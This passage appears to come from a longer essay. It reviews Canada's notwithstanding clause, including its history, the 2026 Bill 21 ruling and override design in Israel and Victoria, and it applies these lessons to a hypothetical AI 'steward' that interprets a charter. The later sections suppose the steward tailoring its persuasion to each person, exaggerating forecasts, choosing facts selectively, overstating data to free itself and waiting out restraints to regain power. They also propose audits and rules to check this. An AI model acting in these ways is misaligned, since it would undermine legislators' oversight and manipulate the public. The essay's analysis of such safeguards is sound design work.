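| Year | Law | Earlier court decisions | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Quebec: all existing statutes, then new ones | None | The practice largely stopped after 1985 |
| 1986 | Saskatchewan: an order ending a strike by public servants | An appeal court had found a similar law in breach | The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1987 |
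| 1988 | Quebec: French-only outdoor signs | *Ford* had rejected a wider ban | Quebec allowed other languages in 1993 |
| 2000 | Alberta: marriage for opposite-sex couples only | Rulings for gay rights, but none on this law | It failed because marriage is a federal matter |
| 2018 | Saskatchewan: funding for non-Catholic pupils in Catholic schools | A trial judge had found a breach | An appeal court reversed the ruling in 2020 |
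| 2019 | Quebec: no religious symbols for some public employees | A judge had suspended part of an earlier law on face coverings | Quebec renewed the override in 2024 |
| 2021 | Ontario: limits on election advertising | A judge had struck down the same limits | Courts struck them down under the right to vote, which section 33 does not cover |
| 2022 | Ontario: an order forbidding a school workers' strike | The Supreme Court had recognised a right to strike in 2015 | Ontario repealed the law within two weeks |
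| 2023 | Saskatchewan: parental consent for a pupil's new name or pronouns | A judge had suspended an earlier policy without deciding its validity | The litigation continued |
| 2025 | Alberta: an order ending a teachers' strike | The 2015 right to strike | The teachers returned to work |

Quebec's 1988 sign law was the first override to respond directly to a Supreme Court ruling. Within days of *Ford*, the province brought back the French-only rule for outdoor signs while allowing other languages indoors. Three English-speaking ministers resigned from the Quebec cabinet. Anger in the rest of Canada also helped defeat the Meech Lake Accord, a set of amendments meant to win Quebec's consent to the constitution. Politicians elsewhere learned to avoid the clause. In 1998 Alberta's government tried to use it to cap compensation for people the province had forcibly sterilised, but withdrew the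 bill almost at once after a public outcry. Brosseau and colleagues count only three uses outside Quebec before 2018, and the federal Parliament has never invoked the clause.

Twelve of the 26 invocations and attempts date from 2018 or later, and they come from five provinces. *Democracy and the Notwithstanding Clause* concludes that the "era of political restraint appears to be over". Scholars used to ask whether disuse was making the power illegitimate, but they now worry that governments have come to treat its use as normal, as *Paper Tiger No More* describes.

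Ontario shows how the change happened. In 2018 a judge ruled against a law that cut the number of wards in Toronto from 47 to 25 in the middle of a municipal election. Premier Doug Ford's government introduced a bill to override the ruling and met strong opposition, but a higher court suspended the ruling before the bill passed. Three years later another judge struck down the province's restrictions on election advertising by unions and other outside groups. This time the government re-enacted them within a week under section 33. The Centre for Constitutional Studies, in *A Call to Action* (2025), says that fewer people objected than in 2018 and that their criticism carried less weight. It sees a trend in which the public cares less about each use of the clause than about the one before.

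### The override that Ontario withdrew

The next use in Ontario broke that trend. In autumn 2022 the province was negotiating with the Canadian Union of Public Employees over the pay of about 55,000 education workers, including caretakers, classroom assistants and early childhood educators. On 30 October the union gave the legally required five days' notice of a strike. The government introduced Bill 28, the Keeping Students in Class Act, the next day.

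The bill imposed a four-year contract with annual rises of 2.5 per cent for the lowest-paid workers and 1.5 per cent for the others. It also banned the strike, with fines of up to 4,000 Canadian dollars a day for a worker and 500,000 for the union. The law was likely to fail in court because the Supreme Court had recognised a right to strike in 2015. The government therefore declared that the law operated notwithstanding the Charter's protections of expression, association, liberty and equality. The legislature passed it on 3 November.

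The workers walked out the next morning anyway, and schools closed across the province. Other unions, including some that had supported Ford in that year's election, promised to join them, and their leaders discussed a general strike. In polls, most Ontarians blamed the government. On 7 November Ford offered to repeal the law if the workers went back, and they did. A week later the legislature unanimously repealed it in about twenty minutes and deemed it never to have been in force. Before the end of the month, the two sides reached an agreement that gave most workers larger rises.

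Some scholars thought the override itself was defensible. In 1987 the Supreme Court refused to find a right to strike in the Charter. It reversed itself only in 2015, when Justice Rosalie Abella wrote that it was time to give the right "constitutional benediction". Sigalet (2022), in *Notwithstanding judicial benediction*, objects that judges should interpret rights, not create them, and asks readers to judge Bill 28 accordingly. On this view, Ontario used the clause as intended, to reject a questionable reading of the Charter.

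Ontario's Bill 28 failed because the education workers whose rights it overrode refused to work, and the government needed them. It therefore does not prove, as is often claimed, that voters will punish an abusive override. When a similar law ended a three-week strike by Alberta's teachers in 2025, they returned to their classrooms and the law survived. Few minorities could respond to an override by closing a province's schools. If a steward ran the transport system, workers also could not stop a travel ban by refusing to enforce it, so a government that overrode the steward's interpretation would have less to fear than Ontario's did.

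### How public an override is

Defenders of section 33 expected publicity to restrain its use. Because a legislature must openly declare that it is overriding rights, they thought the press would report the declaration and voters would demand a good reason. In a 2001 article, the constitutional scholar Tsvi Kahana checked this against the early record. As Billingsley reports, he found that the duty to declare an override had not usually drawn media or public attention. Many early overrides protected measures such as pension rules that treated men and women differently, or subsidies for young farmers. Kahana concluded that people noticed an override when the law itself was controversial and easy to understand, and that the wording of the declaration made little difference.

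Some of that silence was harmless. Kahana (2023) surveys the clause's first forty years in *The Notwithstanding Clause in Canada* and judges that most uses were temporary, helped people or eased a transition to new rules. He classes three as "tyrannical", two of them from the last four years he studied.

The recent overrides have attracted more notice, but they have seldom done a government much political harm. Quebec's governing party won more seats in the election after its ban on religious symbols, and Ford's party won again in 2022 and 2025. *Combating Canada's Notwithstanding Clause*, a 2025 essay on the Blog of the APA, complains that governments now use the clause regularly without serious backlash. These results show that ministers had little reason to fear using the clause, though not that voters approved of the overrides, since elections are decided on many issues. Legislatures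 have also debated the overrides little. Of the bills invoking the clause that have passed since 2018, about half passed within a month, often within a week.

In addition to a declaration, a steward's charter could require the legislature to debate the steward's reading separately from the rest of the bill and hold a recorded vote on it. That would stop legislators from burying an override in a long statute, though it could not make the public care.

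### Overriding before the court has ruled

Legislatures can also invoke section 33 before any court has considered a law, which lawyers call pre-emptive use. Quebec did this with its blanket override and again with Bill 21, its ban on religious symbols, which included a declaration from the day it passed. Pre-emptive use reverses the Canadian default, because it protects the law whatever a court would have found. It also removes the main reason to ask a court for a ruling, and legislators vote without knowing what judges would have said about the right.

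In *Understanding the Notwithstanding Mechanism* (2002), Kahana sets out three theories of what section 33 is for. Paul Weiler, who promoted the idea of an override before 1982, saw it as a way to correct judges' mistakes after they had ruled. Brian Slattery thought a legislature that was sure its law was constitutional could use it in advance to prevent such a mistake. Lorraine Weinrib held that a legislature using it makes an exception to a right, and so admits that its law might be unconstitutional. Kahana objects that the second and third theories permit pre-emptive use, which silences the court and denies people the chance to present their case. In his own account, the court leads a national discussion of what the Charter means, and a legislature may reject the court's conclusion only after the Supreme Court has ruled.

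Lougheed, the former premier, came to a similar view and proposed an amendment that would ban overrides until all appeals were over (Mene 2025, *The Pre-emptive Use of Section 33 of the Charter*). When Ontario used the clause for Bill 28, David Lametti, the federal justice minister, objected that the clause was meant to give legislatures the last word and that using it first "guts Canadian democracy". The Hub replies that pre-emptive use has been the historical norm, even excluding Quebec's blanket override.

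Historical practice is a weak justification, but legislatures have a more practical one, which is that litigation is slow. Opponents challenged Bill 21 in 2019, and the Supreme Court did not rule until 27 November 2026, when it upheld most of the law, as CityNews reported in *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law* (2026). Judges can also suspend a measure before deciding whether it breaches a right. Saskatchewan's policy on pupils' pronouns began on 22 August 2023, and a judge suspended it until a full hearing. The province then put the same requirement in an Act and declared that it applied notwithstanding three sections of the Charter, according to Mondaq's *UR Pride Case*. A government that had to wait for the Supreme Court could be unable to apply a policy for most of its term.

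That justification would largely disappear with a steward, which could read a bill and publish its view within minutes. A charter could therefore forbid the legislature to override a reading before the steward had given it, and this would cause almost no delay. Legislators could still ignore the reading, but they would know which protection they were removing and for whom.

The objection to pre-emptive use is weaker for a restraining override. If the legislature decided before any epidemic that "confine" includes electronic limits on travel, no one would lose any protection. The legislature would only be deciding without having heard the steward's reasons for a narrower reading, and it could ask for them later.

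### Disagreeing with the court or suspending the right

The three theories Kahana describes also differ on what a legislature is saying when it overrides a court. In Weiler's theory, the legislature is saying that the judges misread the right, while in Weinrib's it is saying that the law should apply even if it breaches the right. Kahana thinks Weinrib's theory fits the text of section 33 best because it treats an override as legislation rather than as something close to a court ruling.

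Sigalet draws the opposite conclusion from the same text. Section 33 gives a law the effect it would have "but for" the overridden provision. In *Legislated Rights as Trumps* (2024), he takes this to mean that the provision still exists and only judicial review is removed. Politicians and voters must then judge whether the law respects the right, and they can hold legislators to that standard. If the right no longer existed for that law, critics would have nothing in the Charter to appeal to.

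Leckey (2024), in *Legislative Choices in Using Section 33 and Judicial Scrutiny*, finds that recent practice is inconsistent with the theory that legislatures use section 33 to disagree with courts about what rights mean. A legislature that acts pre-emptively has no judgment on its law to disagree with, although, like Ontario in 2022, it may be rejecting an earlier ruling on the same right. Quebec in 1982 was protesting against the whole constitutional settlement. The theory fits other cases well, such as Saskatchewan's, where the government thought the trial judge had misunderstood the rules on school funding, appealed, and won. Under *Ford*, legislatures need not give reasons, so all of these legislatures could use nearly identical words, and a reader could not tell from the statutes which of them thought a court had misread the right.

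Canadian courts can tolerate this ambiguity because they only have to leave the law in operation, but a steward would have to keep applying the clause in other cases. Suppose the legislature overrides the steward's objection to the ban on travel between cities by declaring that a travel ban does not "confine" anyone. The steward might treat this as the correct meaning of the word and conclude that the charter also lets it impose travel limits of its own. An override meant to let the government act would have accidentally enlarged the steward's powers. If the legislature instead suspended the clause for this ban, the steward's broad reading would still restrain the steward everywhere else. But the legislature would have to announce that it was confining people in breach of the charter, which it may not believe.

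The legislature could avoid both results by rejecting the steward's reading only for the measure named in the override and stating that the override decided no other question. It could then maintain that the ban was compatible with the charter without changing the clause's meaning for every later case.

### The travel ban under a notwithstanding clause

Under a clause modelled on section 33, the legislature would pass an Act naming the confinement clause, the reading of that clause it rejected, and the travel ban it was permitting. The steward would have to enforce the ban from then on.

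A Canadian law normally operates until a court rules against it. A steward that runs the trains and controls road access could defeat a travel ban on its first day by keeping them open, so the legislature would feel the effect of an adverse reading sooner than a Canadian one does. The steward's reading would work like the order that suspended Saskatchewan's policy before trial, which led to an override within weeks. Legislators in an epidemic would be under far more pressure.

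Weiler defended section 33 by arguing that judges make mistakes, and that legislators will risk defying a popular Charter only when they have a strong conviction and wide public support. On those rare occasions, he thought, legislators were more likely than judges to be right. Saskatchewan's overrides of 1986 and 2018 offer some support, because in both disputes a higher court later took the province's side. But the argument depends on overrides being politically risky. If ministers can override a court's reading of the Charter without losing anything, their decision to do so is no longer evidence that they have a strong conviction or that they are right.

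The political risk of overriding a steward could easily be too high. If a minister overrode an interpreter with an excellent record, the minister would be blamed for any harm that followed, whereas deferring would bring no blame. Politicians who defy a court can often quote a dissenting judge, but a single steward would give them no dissent to quote. Most Canadian governments avoided section 33 for three decades, although the text made it easy to use. If legislators were as reluctant to override a steward's readings, the steward would have the last word in practice, despite the override power.

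The opposite failure could follow within the same epidemic. Once the legislature had overridden the steward on travel, it would face more readings on school closures, quarantine and contact tracing. It could save time by copying a standard declaration into every emergency law, as Quebec did with its laws in 1982. The ban on confinement would stay in the charter, and the steward would still object whenever a law breached it, but none of the emergency laws would have to comply.

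Canada went from disuse of section 33 to regular use without any change to its text, so a drafter cannot rely on the text alone to keep overrides both possible and rare. Reducing the shame of an override also removes part of what discourages routine use. A drafter could instead require the legislature to hear the steward's reading and answer it in writing, which would make each override take some work. Ministers with a good case could do that work without disgrace, and copying a standard declaration from one law to the next would not meet the requirement.

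## Whether the interpreter may still speak after it is overridden

When Quebec banned religious symbols for some public employees in 2019, it invoked section 33 of the Canadian Charter in the same statute, so no court could strike the law down for breaching the rights Quebec had overridden. Opponents challenged the law anyway, partly because they wanted judges to declare that it breached those rights even though it would stay in force. Section 33 does not mention such declarations, and Canadian judges disagree about whether a court may make one.

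### The secularism law and two appeal courts

Quebec's Bill 21 forbids teachers, police officers, government lawyers and certain other officials to wear religious symbols at work, including the hijab, turban, kippah and cross. Section 8 separately requires some officials to keep their faces uncovered on duty. Inquisitr's *Canada's Supreme Court upholds most of Quebec's Bill 21* describes Bouchera Chelbi, a teacher who wears a hijab. She is exempt because she already had her job when the law took effect, but she told CBC that she could never expect a promotion.

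Quebec's Court of Appeal upheld almost all of Bill 21 in February 2024. It followed *Ford*, the 1988 ruling that section 33 imposes only requirements of form, and did not rule on whether the law breached the overridden rights. The judges observed that the five-year limit guarantees an election before a legislature can renew an override, according to CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause*.

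Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal took a different view in 2025, in the UR Pride Centre for Sexuality and Gender Diversity's challenge to the province's law on pupils' names and pronouns. As the law firm Langlois explains, the majority held that an override leaves the content of the rights unchanged and only protects the law from section 52(1) of the Constitution Act, 1982, under which a law inconsistent with the constitution is "of no force or effect". On that reasoning, a judge may still say that the law is inconsistent with the Charter, as long as the law continues to operate.

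### How the seven judges voted

Seven of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges heard the Quebec appeal, *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), over four days in March 2026 and gave judgment on 27 November. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote for himself and Justices Suzanne Côté and Malcolm Rowe. Justices Andromache Karakatsanis and Michelle O'Bonsawin wrote together, and Justices Nicholas Kasirer and Sheilah Martin each wrote alone. The table uses the count from *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), an analysis by the Canadian law firm Torys.

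| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Did Quebec meet the formal requirements of section 33? | All seven | None |
| Does section 33 also have limits of substance? (Martin did not decide) | Karakatsanis, Kasirer, O'Bonsawin | Wagner, Côté, Rowe |
| Can the Charter's guarantee of sex equality invalidate the law despite the override? | Karakatsanis, Martin, O'Bonsawin | Wagner, Côté, Kasirer, Rowe |
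| May a court declare a breach despite a valid override? | Karakatsanis, Kasirer, Martin, O'Bonsawin | Wagner, Côté, Rowe |
| Should the court make a declaration about Bill 21? | Karakatsanis, Kasirer, O'Bonsawin | Wagner, Côté, Martin, Rowe |
| Does the face-covering rule for elected members breach the Charter? | All seven | None |

News reports gave other totals, with the Guardian reporting six to one. The plain-language summary on the Supreme Court of Canada's website lists only six judges who found the override valid. It omits Martin, perhaps because she did not decide whether overrides have substantive limits. But she agreed that Quebec had met the formal requirements, which are the only ones a majority of the court has ever recognised.

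Wagner, Côté and Rowe followed *Ford* on substantive limits. Karakatsanis, Kasirer and O'Bonsawin thought that a legislature cannot use section 33 to extinguish a right permanently, or to pass laws incompatible with "the fundamental character of Canada as a free and democratic country", but they accepted that the clause protected Bill 21. Commentators disagree about how the judges divided. *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026), a post on the Canadian public law blog Double Aspect, finds a narrow majority against substantive limits. Torys counts three judges on each side and one undecided, so a later case could still go either way.

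The court struck down only one part of the law, the section 8 requirement of an uncovered face as it applied to members of Quebec's National Assembly. Section 3 of the Charter, which section 33 cannot override, gives citizens the right to vote and to be eligible for a seat in a legislature. All seven judges held that this includes the right to do the job once elected. The requirement could have stopped an elected member who wears a niqab from doing so.

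### Why there was no declaration

Four of the seven judges thought that Bill 21 breached Charter rights and that a court could declare such a breach. The court made no declaration because Martin, one of the four, preferred a stronger remedy.

Section 28 of the Charter guarantees its rights equally to men and women "notwithstanding anything in this Charter". Martin, Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin held that a legislature therefore cannot use section 33 to give women less access to those rights than men. They found that the restrictions fell disproportionately on Muslim women, and they would have invalidated the main provisions. The other four judges treated section 28 as a guide to interpreting the Charter's rights that cannot invalidate a law section 33 protects.

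Martin concluded that section 28 made the provisions invalid, so she saw no need for a declaration as well, though she wrote that she would have made one otherwise. But she was outvoted on section 28, so it did not decide the case for the court. Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin agreed with her on section 28 and would have made a declaration anyway. Double Aspect calls Martin's choice "puzzling".

Majorities held that courts may declare a breach, that Bill 21 breached protected rights, and that section 28 did not invalidate the bill. Together, those conclusions seem to call for a declaration, but only three judges voted for one. Legal theorists call this kind of result a doctrinal paradox. A panel of AI systems that interpreted a charter by majority vote could produce the same result. Its designers would have to decide in advance whether the systems vote on each question or only on the outcome.

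The split also leaves the ruling's authority in doubt. Mach (2026), in *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*, reports that the court settled whether judges can make declarations after an override. But Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that this is a holding of the court. He notes that the official summary of the judgment lists the three judges who would have made a declaration as "dissenting in part". In his view, only Kasirer directly addressed the question, because the other three who favoured declarations would have invalidated the law on other grounds.

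The court will return to the issue in March 2027, when nine judges hear Saskatchewan's appeal in the UR Pride case. Martin left the court on 30 November 2026. Of the nine, three support declarations, three oppose them, and three have not yet given a view. Either side needs two of those last three for a majority.

### Informing voters or advising them

The argument for declarations starts from the five-year limit. Quebec renewed its override in 2024 and must decide again in 2029. To judge that decision, voters need to know whether the law breaches a right, but they may have no court ruling on that question if the legislature used the clause pre-emptively. Karakatsanis wrote that declarations "promote democratic accountability by informing citizens" about what their representatives have overridden. A declaration may also matter to the people affected, even if it changes no votes. Eric Freeman,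 a lawyer for the advocacy group Egale Canada, told Mach that there is value in having an impartial adjudicator confirm that someone has rights and that the government has violated them.

Wagner, Côté and Rowe objected that declarations would draw courts into abstract or advisory rulings. Judges normally decide disputes whose outcome changes somebody's legal position. After a valid override, a teacher who may not wear a hijab at work is in the same legal position whether or not the judges find a breach. This objection is weaker in Canada than it would be in the United States, because Canadian governments can ask courts for advisory opinions, and the 1981 ruling on Trudeau's constitutional plans began with such requests. But those opinions are requested by elected governments, while a declaration after an override is requested by people who lost the vote, about a law that the legislature has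 deliberately protected from the courts.

That puts judges in the middle of a political dispute. In Radio-Canada's *Loi 21 validée par la Cour suprême* (2026), Mathieu Lévesque, interim leader of the party that passed Bill 21, regrets that courts can make declarations. He concedes that they have no legal effect but complains that they create confusion and cast doubt on the defence of Quebec's collective rights. Judges who know their finding will come up in the next election campaign may also feel pressure to soften it or delay it until after the vote. Such cases may become more common. Shalini Konanur, who directs a legal clinic that intervened in the case, told Mach that the ruling gives public interest groups a reason to sue even when an override is valid.

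Both sides may be overestimating how much a declaration would change. Quebec's voters re-elected the government that had overridden their rights, even after a trial judge had severely criticised the law. British governments usually change a law after a declaration, but in Britain the legislature has not already voted to keep the law whatever the judges think. The main judgment on Bill 21 is hard for any voter to use, because its four opinions run to 955 paragraphs and well over 110,000 words, by Double Aspect's estimate. A formal declaration would at least have stated the majority's view of the law in a sentence or two.

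Informing the public therefore seems a better reason for declarations than any effect they may have on elections. The objection that declarations are advisory is strongest when a declaration only repeats what a court said in an earlier case. It is weaker when no court has considered the law, because the declaration then gives the public new information.

### An interpreter that can talk to everyone

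In the epidemic example, the legislature has overridden the steward's objection to a ban on travel between cities. Because the steward gave its reading first, the public already knows why it thought the ban unlawful. The remaining question is what the steward may say while it enforces the ban.

There is a good case for letting the steward speak after it is overridden. People could learn from its dissent which protection they have lost and for how long. If the steward also predicted that people in closed cities would run short of medicine, comparing that prediction with what happened would help them decide whether to keep the override. Silencing the steward would leave the government as the main source of information about its own emergency powers.

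The Canadian arguments for declarations assume several limits on how judges speak. A court waits for somebody to sue, hears both sides, and publishes one set of opinions for everybody. The English Montreal School Board's challenge took seven years and cost it more than a million Canadian dollars, as CityNews reports, and few groups can afford to bring such a case. A steward that ran the transport system would talk to passengers all day. Without saying anything false, it could tell every person it turned away from a train that the ban breached the charter, and choose for each of them the argument most likely to persuade them.

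How much this matters depends on how persuasive an AI can be. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversations with a model shifted political opinions roughly 40 to 50 per cent more than a short written message did. Voters in a constitutional dispute would also hear from ministers, journalists and one another, but the steward would presumably be far more capable than the models in that experiment.

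The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. If the same were true of a steward, its success in changing people's minds would be poor evidence that it was right.

By campaigning against an override, the steward could therefore defeat its purpose without disobeying it. The steward could enforce the travel ban faithfully while persuading voters to end it, and if it nearly always succeeded, the legislature would have gained only a delay. When others can answer the steward's argument with similar skill, it is reasonable to see this as democracy working as it should, since people have heard an argument and accepted it. But if the steward is much more persuasive than its opponents, the vote would be weak evidence of what people would have decided after a fair debate.

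### Rules for an overridden steward

The British civil service has a procedure for officials who object to an instruction but must still carry it out. The most senior official in a department answers to Parliament for its spending. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the official considers poor value, the official can ask for a written direction. If the minister gives one, the official follows it and does not campaign against the minister afterwards, and the department normally publishes the exchange.

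A charter could give the steward a similar right to make one written statement after each override. The statement would name the reading that the legislature rejected and the people who lost protection, and it would include forecasts that others could check later. Everybody would receive the same text, so the steward could not adapt it to each reader. A limit of two or three pages would make it more useful to voters than a 532-page judgment. Written text also appears to be less persuasive than conversation, if the 2025 experiment is a good guide.

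The drawback is that the steward might learn something important after it has made its permitted statement. Suppose that a month into the travel ban, infected people begin avoiding clinics for fear that a positive test will trap them in the city. The government needs to know this. A charter could require the steward to keep publishing facts on a fixed schedule while forbidding further argument about the clause, but the steward could still argue through its choice of facts. Officials could reduce that risk by listing the figures they want in advance, but they would then miss dangers they had not thought to ask about, which are the ones a superintelligent adviser is most likely to notice. The steward might send warnings about anything outside the list to an independent auditor, who would decide which to publish.

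Allowing only one statement also gives the steward a reason to exaggerate, since it cannot issue a stronger warning later. Publishing each new forecast alongside its earlier ones and what happened in those cases would make exaggeration easier to spot.

A rule against lobbying would stop the steward from raising the override with legislators or the public on its own initiative, but it is harder to decide what the steward should say when people ask. A legislator preparing to vote on renewal might reasonably want its honest opinion, and a passenger might ask whether the ban is legal. If the steward answers everyone freely, millions of private conversations could have the same effect as a campaign, but if it pretends to have no opinion, it deceives the people it serves. Training an AI to conceal its views from its overseers would also be dangerous, because they rely on its candour to detect other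 problems.

The steward could avoid lying by saying that it has an opinion, that the charter restricts how it may argue for that opinion, and that its published statement sets the opinion out. It could still answer factual questions, such as how many people the ban affects. Such a limited reply is less candid than a full answer, since the legislator cannot question the steward about its reasoning. A public hearing would make up for much of this, because legislators could question the steward on the record, with critics present, and anyone could read its answers.

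Enforcing such a rule would require checks on conversations that are otherwise private. Auditors could have test users with different political opinions ask the same questions about the ban, then compare the answers. Systematic differences would suggest that the steward was tailoring its case. This method would be less likely to detect indirect influence, such as mentioning separated families whenever somebody asked about train times.

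The remaining rule would have the legislature publish a reply beside the steward's statement. California does something similar for ballot measures, printing arguments for and against in the official guide it sends to voters, with rebuttals and limits on length. Legislators would have to explain why they had rejected the steward's reading, and readers would see both cases together. But if the steward wrote much better than the legislators, printing the two side by side might only make the difference more obvious. The legislators could ask another AI for help, but it would have to be independent of the steward to be of much use, because a copy of the steward might share its judgments and make the legislators' case badly.

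These rules restrain the steward's candour as well as its influence, so it matters what kind of override they apply to. After an enabling override like the one on the travel ban, the steward mostly speaks about protections other people have lost, but after a restraining override, which orders it to stop using electronic travel limits, it would be arguing to regain its own powers. People would still need its estimate of how many more will die without the limits, but would have more reason to distrust it. The stricter rules fit that case best. The steward could publish its forecast and the data behind it, and independent epidemiologists would argue for restoring the limits if they found the forecast convincing.

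## Who may override, for how long, and what they cannot touch

Drafters of an override clause must decide who may use it, how many votes that takes, whether users must give reasons, when the override ends and which rights it cannot override. Canada, Israel and the Australian state of Victoria have made different choices. The table compares these choices with Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty under which governments may suspend some rights in an emergency.

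| | Canada, section 33 | Israel, freedom of occupation | Victoria, section 31 | Covenant, Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An ordinary majority of a legislature | A majority of all members, 61 of 120 | An ordinary majority of Parliament | The national government |
| Grounds | None | None | "Exceptional circumstances" | An emergency threatening the life of the nation |
| Expiry | Five years, renewable | Four years | Five years, renewable | When the emergency ends |
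| Out of reach | Voting, mobility and language rights, among others | Every other right, since the clause covers only this one | Nothing | Life, and freedom from torture and slavery, among others |

### How many votes it takes

Israel's threshold is slightly higher than Canada's. Under the Knesset's *Basic-Law* (1994) on freedom of occupation, a law that violates this freedom is valid if a majority of all members pass it and it states that it applies despite the Basic Law. If only 80 of the 120 members vote, 41 can pass an ordinary law, but an override still needs 61 votes.

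The 61-vote requirement prevents a government from passing an override when few members are present, but it hardly hinders one with a stable majority. The same 61 votes can also amend the Basic Law itself, so a coalition could abolish the right as easily as override it. An override is milder only because it covers a single law and lapses after four years.

In 2023 Israel's governing coalition, which held 64 seats, proposed letting 61 members of parliament protect almost any law from the Supreme Court. The threshold was no lower than in the existing override clause, but the proposal would have extended the override from one economic freedom to nearly every right, in a country with a single legislative chamber. *The Constrained Override* reports that Aharon Barak, a former president of the court, compared calls for such an override to a coup with tanks. After months of mass protests, Prime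 Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had dropped the override from his plans.

In most parliamentary systems, party discipline means that the majority votes as the government wishes, so a simple-majority rule would in practice let a prime minister and a few colleagues override a steward. For an enabling override, drafters could require enough votes that some must come from the opposition.

A restraining override needs fewer safeguards, and drafters might let a minority impose one. Canada already gives a minority a veto over one emergency power. Under Department of Justice Canada's *Constitution Act, 1982* (1982), a legislature may extend its term past five years in time of war, invasion or insurrection unless more than a third of its members vote against it. If a third of legislators could likewise suspend the steward's electronic travel limits, a governing party that liked the steward's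 reading could not protect the steward from an override. An opposition could also abuse this power by halting life-saving measures to embarrass the government, so a minority's suspension should end within days unless a majority confirms it.

### Exceptional circumstances in Victoria

Victoria's Charter of Human Rights and Responsibilities, passed in 2006, is an ordinary statute. Judges can declare a law inconsistent with it but cannot strike the law down. Section 31 also lets Parliament override the listed rights. Whoever introduces the override must explain to Parliament the exceptional circumstances that justify it. The official notes on the original bill gave threats to national security and states of emergency as examples.

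*Of Parole and Public Emergencies* (Debeljak, 2022) counts three uses of Victoria's override clause. One kept a national scheme for regulating lawyers uniform, and two kept prisoners from getting parole. The first parole law, in 2014, named Julian Knight, who had killed seven people in a mass shooting in 1987 and whose minimum term of 27 years was about to end. It allowed his release only if he was dying or seriously incapacitated and no longer dangerous. The minister told Parliament that he thought the law was compatible with the Victorian Charter but that a court might disagree. The exceptional circumstances he cited for the override were the need to make Knight serve all or nearly all of his life sentences and to protect the public from him.

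Some members pointed out that the parole board was very unlikely to release Knight anyway. The debate filled eight pages of the official record, and none of the five members who spoke discussed the Victorian Charter explicitly.

When Covid-19 produced a real state of emergency in 2020, Parliament passed its main emergency law without an override. The government relied instead on the ordinary rule that lets a law limit rights if the limits are reasonable and justified. Debeljak finds the contrast curious. Her analysis suggests this may be because a government must show that an ordinary limit on a right is proportionate but can override the right without showing this. She argues for repealing section 31, as an official review recommended in 2015, because Parliament can keep any law in force without it.

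A charter for a steward could also include ordinary limits in its bans. If the ban on confinement allowed "proportionate restrictions to protect life", a government might never need to override it to impose a travel ban. But the steward would then have to judge what is proportionate, which is a much broader question than what "confine" means, whereas a strict clause with an override leaves that judgment to people.

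Victoria also requires the minister to give reasons for an override, but the override remains valid without them. A charter could instead provide that an enabling override has no effect until the legislature publishes its reasons. A parliamentary clerk could check that the statement exists and identifies the interpretation it rejects. Only legislators and voters should judge whether the reasons are adequate, because a steward that could reject them would regain the final decision. For a restraining override, the legislature could give its reasons afterwards, so that the steward would have to stop at once.

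### Whether renewal makes legislators think again

A Canadian override expires after five years, so the protection it suspended returns if the legislature does nothing. To keep the override, its supporters must find time to pass a new bill every five years. They may renew it as often as they like (Centre for Constitutional Studies, *Notwithstanding Clause*, 2019), but an election normally comes before each renewal.

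The *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests this may be enough to discourage persistent overrides, and notes that no legislature outside Quebec renewed an override made before 2018. This is weak evidence because there were only three such overrides. Yukon's never came into force, and Saskatchewan's and Alberta's had proved unnecessary or ineffective.

Quebec's French-only rule for outdoor signs is a better example. In 1993, the year its override was due to expire, the UN Human Rights Committee concluded that the rule breached the International Covenant. The committee's opinion was not binding, but Quebec changed the law to allow other languages alongside more prominent French, and left out the override.

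The renewal of Bill 21, by contrast, changed neither the parties' positions nor the law's restrictions. Quebec's National Assembly passed the ban on religious symbols in June 2019 by 73 votes to 35, and renewed the override in May 2024. By then, legislators could draw on a trial judge's findings and five years' experience, including research that CBC reported in 2022 as showing a "devastating" impact on religious minorities. The governing Coalition Avenir Québec and the Parti Québécois were again in favour, and the Liberals and Québec solidaire were again against. The renewal's official title gave its purpose as preserving "the principle of parliamentary sovereignty", which is an argument for letting legislators decide regardless of the merits of their decision.

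The expiry date therefore forced a vote in 2024 but apparently led to little reconsideration. An outside opinion may have prompted reconsideration in 1993, but Quebec's Court of Appeal gave legislators no such opinion on Bill 21 in 2024. A charter could require the steward to report on the override's effects before each renewal, so that legislators would at least have new facts to consider.

Five years would be far too long for a travel ban in an epidemic. Debeljak argues that even in Victoria the length of an override should depend on the situation that prompted it, and Mene recommends a shorter mandatory review for Canada. A limit of three months might suit a travel ban. But if the steward objected to dozens of emergency measures, a short limit would produce dozens of renewals, and tired legislators would be tempted to pass them in one batch. Requiring a separate vote on each would make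 batching harder but would take up legislative time, which is scarce in an epidemic.

### When a restraint runs out

Suppose the legislature orders the steward to switch off its electronic travel limits, and the order expires after five years, as under the Canadian model. When the order lapses, the steward regains the power it had claimed, on the reading the legislature rejected, whereas the lapse of an enabling override gives people back a protection. The steward would only have to keep running until the order expired, without disobeying it or persuading anyone to change it. By then, many of the legislators who voted for the restraint might have left office.

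A restraining override should therefore last until people lift it. The steward could request a review once a year, and a simple majority could lift the restraint in a day. Courts have not needed such a rule, because judges do not gain the power to run anything themselves when a Canadian override expires.

Permanent restraints would accumulate, and some would do harm. A restraint imposed during a mild epidemic might still be in force when a deadly one began, and people could die while the legislature assembled to lift the restraint. The legislature could reduce this danger by specifying in advance when the restraint would end, for example once the death rate passed a stated level. Someone other than the steward would have to certify the death rate, since the steward could otherwise overstate it to free itself.

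A government might also disguise an enabling override as a restraining one to avoid the expiry date. If the charter obliged the steward to supply medicine to everyone, an order to stop supplying a rebellious district would look like a restraint because it tells the steward not to do something, but it would strip people of a protection. A sensible rule would give permanent force only to orders that stop the steward from coercing people, such as by blocking their travel, and would let orders that withhold help expire.

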